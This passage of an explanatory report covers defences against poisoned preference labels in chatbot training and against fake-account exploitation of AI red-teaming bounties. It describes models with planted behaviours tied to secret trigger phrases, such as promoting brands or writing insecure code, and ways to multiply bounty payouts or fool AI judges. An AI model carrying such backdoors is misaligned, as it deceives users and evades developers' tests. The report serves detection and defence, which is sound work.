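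They tested both methods on 160,000 Reddit comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test. They scored each model by its distance from one trained on the original labels, so 0 means no difference. When the attacker flipped the labels with the largest effect, ordinary DPO scored 0.155, the gentler version 0.064 and full removal 0.018. The gain was much smaller against an attacker who chose labels to reach a particular target. In that test, adding removal to a method that already kept the model close to its starting point lowered the score from 0.130 to 0.118.

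The defence can discard a lot of data. Removing 30% meant losing 48,000 comparisons. The developer also has to guess the largest number of false labels in advance. Guessing too low voids the mathematical guarantee, and guessing too high removes good data. In tests on three datasets, the versions that also kept the model close to its starting point beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were false. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. Attacks on 1% to 5% of the data are easier to carry out, so this defence is a poor default for most developers.

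Another approach is to remove the incentive to lie. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that existing methods are not strategyproof. Their proof uses an example with two raters. In one version, one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1.0 against 0.75. But if the first rater also pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their preferences about warmth cancel out and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

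A single rater who gives false labels can provably make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. A strategyproof method, under which no rater gains by lying, prevents this manipulation, but with k raters it can do k times worse than the best result in some situations, because it has to follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Conitzer found a similar problem in voting with extra accounts, where a rule that nobody can exploit also stops responding to what people want.

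One compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and use the median for each quality, leaving some room for error. A median is much harder to move than an average. If 10 of 100 accounts report extreme preferences in the same direction, the median moves only from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the honest raters. But the method treats each account as a separate person, so someone who controls more than half of the accounts controls the median.

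The guarantee also requires far more data than developers collect. One part of the possible error scales as k × √(d/n), where k is the number of raters, d is the number of qualities, and n is the number of labels per rater. With 143 raters and 10 qualities, each rater would need to supply about 204,000 labels to bring this term down to 1, whereas Anthropic's raters averaged about 2,370. The method may work better in practice than the guarantee implies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues offer only theory, and their model of preferences is much simpler than a real chatbot.

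### Separate data and tests before release

Using different data for different stages of training looks more practical. Baumgärtner and colleagues took answers from a model that had learned from altered data and had a clean reward model choose among them. The reward model rarely picked the planted answers unless they made up most of the set. They didn't train a chatbot on these choices, so the test covers only part of the process. Separate datasets are also not enough if the same people worked on both. The developer should use different raters for each stage, preferably from different vendors, though this leaves less data for each.

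Standard tests before release will miss most of these attacks. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the smaller reward model was right on 73% of ordinary test comparisons before any data was altered and 74% after 10% was altered. In most of Fu and colleagues' experiments, answers to ordinary prompts changed by less than 2%.

More specific tests have a better chance of detecting planted behaviour. The developer can ask the old and new versions the same questions and count how often each one mentions particular brands, takes a political side or writes insecure code. If a planted behaviour appears in 1% of answers, 300 questions give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Tests for false facts should include both open and multiple-choice questions, because the two formats gave very different results in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

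A test will reveal a behaviour that depends on a secret phrase only if it happens to include the phrase, so it is easier to search the training data. The developer can train a reward model on labels from trusted staff and then, for each common phrase, count how often the model disagrees with the raters on prompts containing it. If the trusted model is right 73% of the time, it should disagree with about 57 of 212 honest labels, but about 155 of 212 flipped ones. Nobody in these studies tried this check, and it would miss a group that used many different phrases. It would also flag subjects on which the staff and the raters honestly disagree, so someone has to read the flagged comparisons before deleting them.

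## Running red-teaming bounties that extra accounts cannot exploit

Unlike a ranking site, the organiser of a red-teaming bounty can rerun a submission to see whether it works. A prompt that makes a model misbehave is equally useful to the developer no matter who sent it. False findings are therefore less worrying than false votes, and the main danger is that one person collects several payments for one real finding. Extra accounts can also get around submission limits and bans, let people approve their own entries, and distort estimates of how often a model fails.

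### What ten accounts earn under different payment rules

Suppose a contest splits $100,000 equally among 100 entrants, so each gets $1,000. If one of them enters under ten names, the money is split among 109 accounts, and that person collects about $9,170. Everyone else's share falls to about $917.

Paying per finding is no safer if every account can claim the same finding. Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, held the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* in 2025. A successful attack, or "break", counted once per user, model and type of behaviour. One part of the prize money was a $15,000 pool divided among all the breaks, so 3,000 breaks would earn $5 each. The table applies this pool to the case of a person with 30 breaks who repeats them on ten accounts.

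| Payment rule | One account | Ten accounts, same findings |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 split equally among 100 entrants | $1,000 | $9,170 |
| $15,000 split among 3,000 breaks, 30 of them this person's | $150 | $1,376 |
| $1,000 per distinct fault, shared by the five people who reported it | $200 | $714 |
| $1,000 per distinct fault, all to the first report | $1,000 if first | $1,000 if first |

Gray Swan's contest had $171,800 in prizes, but only $25,800 went to people who were first to break a model in every required way. The other 85% was for prizes, such as those for leaderboard places, that a second account could have won with copied findings. The easiest to exploit was probably the $100 prize for each of the first 50 newcomers to break a model. Gray Swan paid only users who had earned at least $100, which made it pointless to collect small sums through many accounts, but the newcomer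 prize met that minimum on its own. The contest therefore depended heavily on its rule of one registration per person.

### Deciding which reports describe the same fault

If a bounty pays only for the first report of each flaw, resubmitting that report from other accounts earns nothing. In its bounty for security flaws in its software, Anthropic pays for the first report it can reproduce and makes one payment for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

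In software, two flaws usually have the same cause if one repair fixes both. It's harder to tell with a language model, which has no faulty line of code. If a model gives the same forbidden answer in French and in Polish, it's unclear whether that is one fault or two. Entrants can earn more by splitting one finding into several, and submitting the versions from different accounts makes them look like independent discoveries.

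An organiser could adapt the software test by training a filter to block the first finding and checking whether it also blocks the second. This is slow, so most contests need a simpler definition, published before anyone enters. Gray Swan's definition, one behaviour on one model, would work if it applied to the whole contest instead of to each user. But the prizes might then run out on the first day, leaving nobody with a financial reason to keep looking.

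Organisers also tend to bend first-finder rules. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a challenge to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. It offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single "universal" jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, including one for a "borderline-universal" jailbreak. Paying for near misses is fair to people who did real work, but it also gives a winner a reason to submit a variation under another name. Organisers should check whether the recipients are connected before making such payments.

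### Rules on accounts, teams and automation

Gray Swan bans multiple registrations across its platform and disqualifies people from a challenge if they break its rules. Its 2025 agent contest also banned automation. Another of its contests, Proving Ground, lets entrants write attacks with AI tools but requires them to send every message by hand. This rule will be hard to enforce because AI agents can now operate a website themselves. A contest at the hacker conference DEF CON instead gave entrants a tool for automated testing. One winner described the tool for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as a huge boost.

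OpenAI relies more on choosing who can take part. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five biosafety questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, already have a ChatGPT account, and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic (2025) also made its jailbreak bounty invite-only. Inventing ten believable researchers is much harder than opening ten accounts, but selecting people by experience can exclude talented people with no track record.

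OpenAI's 2025 contest to find faults in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b was open to teams of up to five people. Each team could enter once, and ten winning teams were to receive $50,000 each, according to Turkmenportal. *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, a page for entrants, gives a limit of five distinct issues per team. A group that posed as two teams could have submitted ten issues and won up to $100,000.

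Anthropic's security bounty requires researchers to open test accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the company that hosts the programme, and to label their traffic with their HackerOne username. It doesn't limit how many accounts a researcher can open, but Anthropic can see which ones belong together as long as researchers comply. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of ways to evade account bans and automation checks, so someone who finds one may be able to earn money by reporting it.

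None of these rules pages lists people whom the organisers have disqualified, so outsiders can't tell how often anyone enforces the rules.

### Repeated attempts and friendly judges

Under a first-finder rule, extra accounts still give a cheat more chances to get a false finding accepted. Suppose an AI judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attacks, and each attempt is independent. Someone who submits 50 failed attacks has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. A limit of five submissions per account would reduce this to about 10%, but using ten accounts would bring it back to 64%. A second judge should therefore check every entry before payment, without seeing the first verdict.

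If participants judge each other's entries, a cheat can also join as a judge. Suppose three judges, drawn at random from a pool of 50, decide each entry by majority. Someone with ten accounts in the pool would control the majority for about 10% of entries, and could keep submitting entries until their accounts controlled the vote on one. Gray Swan avoided this by using AI judges, with appeals to experts from the UK AI Security Institute. An organiser that needs volunteer judges should choose people who can't enter the contest.

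### Floods of reports in software bounties

The best evidence on floods of AI-written reports comes from bounties for flaws in ordinary software rather than for misbehavior in AI models. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay between $500 and $10,000 per flaw. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in a talk that about one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that this fell to one in 20 or 30 after people began using AI to write reports (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

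Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans did little because a banned user could open a new account the next day. The project closed its bounty at the end of January 2026.

The reports then got much better. By April, 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, though curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025 (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Ending the bounty may have driven away people who only wanted money. But AI tools were also improving, and Stenberg's first impression in February was that ending payments had made little difference. During one bad week in October, about ten reports arrived each day, and Stenberg counted thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting at the end of it. The project began handling all but the most serious reports in public so that more people could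 help.

In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The curl team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Knowing who sent a report doesn't reduce the work of checking it. The curl team had asked for the scan and knew who sent the results, but still had to assess all 45.

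Other programmes had similar trouble in 2026:

- Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for others, received more than four times its usual number of reports during three weeks in March. Most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for the same reason.
- In October, Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty until 2027. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, quotes Google as saying that "the vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid.
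- The Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source projects, paused its payments because people were finding flaws faster than projects could repair them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* carries HackerOne's statement.

Extra accounts may have played only a small part in this, because thousands of people with the same AI tools can cause the same flood of reports. These tools also make it harder to tell when one person is behind several accounts. Stenberg noticed that curl now receives very detailed duplicate reports, but a close match doesn't prove that one person sent both, just as matching ratings can come from different raters who consult the same chatbot.

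There seem to be no public figures on how many entries in AI red-teaming bounties are invalid, copied or sent from extra accounts. Anthropic's 2025 challenge drew 339 people and more than 300,000 chats, or about 900 each. A more recent contest had 464 people and over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. No human team could read that many entries closely, but a computer can rerun an attack on a chatbot more easily than an engineer can assess a claimed flaw in curl. A flood of entries should therefore do less damage to an AI bounty, provided that the organiser automates the first check. The incentive to cheat is growing, since Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026, its largest prize pool so far.

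### Deposits and reputation

A deposit that the organiser keeps if a report is worthless adds a cost to every report, which senders can't reduce by using more accounts. A reader's comment under Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for a real bug. With curl's old rewards, $10 would have been too low. If one report in 25 earns $500, the average report brings in $20. A sender who loses a $10 deposit on the other 24 still makes about $10 per report, but with a $25 deposit would lose $4 per report. To make a 1% chance at the top reward of $10,000 unprofitable, the deposit would have to exceed $101.

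With a $25 deposit, a careful researcher who is right four times out of five would lose only $5 per report on average. But $25 is a lot of money in some countries, and an organiser who keeps deposits has a reason to reject reports. The organiser should also return deposits for honest mistakes, since about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in 2026 described real bugs that weren't security flaws. Deposits don't deter copied findings, because a copy of a real finding is valid and the sender gets the deposit back.

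Reputation requirements reduce the number of reports staff have to read. Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript, introduced a requirement based on Signal, a HackerOne score that reflects how a person's earlier reports turned out. This makes bans more effective, because a banned person's new account starts without a record. The curl project limits each contributor to two open code proposals at a time, but someone with 50 accounts could have 100.

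An organiser could instead put all newcomers' reports in one queue and read, for example, five a day. This limits the daily work however many accounts one person opens, but honest newcomers may have to wait. If one person sends 45 of the 50 reports in the queue, someone else's could take ten days to be read. Reports that pass an automatic test should skip the queue.

### Identity checks before payment

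An organiser can spare most participants an identity check by checking only those who are about to be paid. In Anthropic's 2025 challenge, this would have meant checking four teams instead of 339 people. The organiser should announce the check before the contest, so that nobody works for a month and then discovers they can't collect the prize.

A check at this stage won't stop people from using extra accounts to evade limits or having friends collect the money. Suppose the person with ten accounts in the $100,000 contest pays nine friends 20% of each $917 share. The friends get about $1,650 in total, and the cheat keeps about $7,520 instead of $1,000. A first-finder rule would leave no extra shares to collect. Changing the payment rule is therefore more useful and less expensive than a stricter identity check.

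### Reproducing findings automatically

Automatically reproducing each reported attack is the best first filter for an AI bounty, because it tests the finding regardless of who sent it. Models don't always answer the same way, so the organiser has to decide how often an attack must work to qualify. OpenAI's safety bounty requires attacks that hijack an AI agent to work at least 50% of the time.

Suppose the organiser runs each attack 20 times and accepts it if it works at least ten times. An attack that works 70% of the time will pass 98% of tests, and one that works 30% of the time will pass about 5%. But if someone submits the weaker attack from ten accounts and each submission gets a new test, the chance that at least one passes rises to 39%. The organiser should therefore combine the results for identical attacks instead of starting again for each account. It also needs to save the exact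 version and settings of the model, or an honest submission may fail because the developer has since updated the model.

Reproduction can't show whether an answer is harmful or a finding is new, so people still have to judge the entries that pass. Reproduction must also be required for everything that earns money. In March 2026, Google began requiring stronger proof for some tiers of its open-source bounty, such as a successful automated reproduction or an accepted fix, according to CSO Online (2026). It still paused the programme seven months later.

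### How repeated findings distort estimates of failure

Contest results are also used to measure how robust AI models are. NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI centre analysed a large red-teaming contest with Gray Swan and several AI companies, partly for this purpose. Repeated entries can make the results misleading even if those entries earn no bounty.

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts against a model and 50 succeed, a rate of 5%. If one person then uses ten accounts to send a successful prompt 200 more times, and it works every time, the rate rises to 21% although nobody has found anything new. Someone who wanted the model to look safe could instead lower the rate by sending hundreds of prompts they expect to fail.

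Copies can also make it look as if few faults remain. One way to estimate the total is to compare two groups that searched separately:

estimated total = (faults found by group 1 × faults found by group 2) / faults found by both

If the groups find 40 and 30 faults, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 58, so about 42 remain. Suppose someone in the first group also has an account in the second and uses it to resubmit 12 faults that only the first group had found. The second group's count rises to 42 and the overlap to 24, so the estimated total falls to 70. The developer would think 12 faults remained instead of 42.

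Deleting every duplicate would cause the opposite problem, because the estimate depends on real overlap between independent searchers. The organiser should keep duplicates in the log, mark accounts that seem linked, and count each linked group as one person. To compare models, the organiser can run every distinct successful attack the same number of times on each model. The failure rates then won't depend on how many accounts sent each attack, although they will still make models that few people tried to break look safer than they are.
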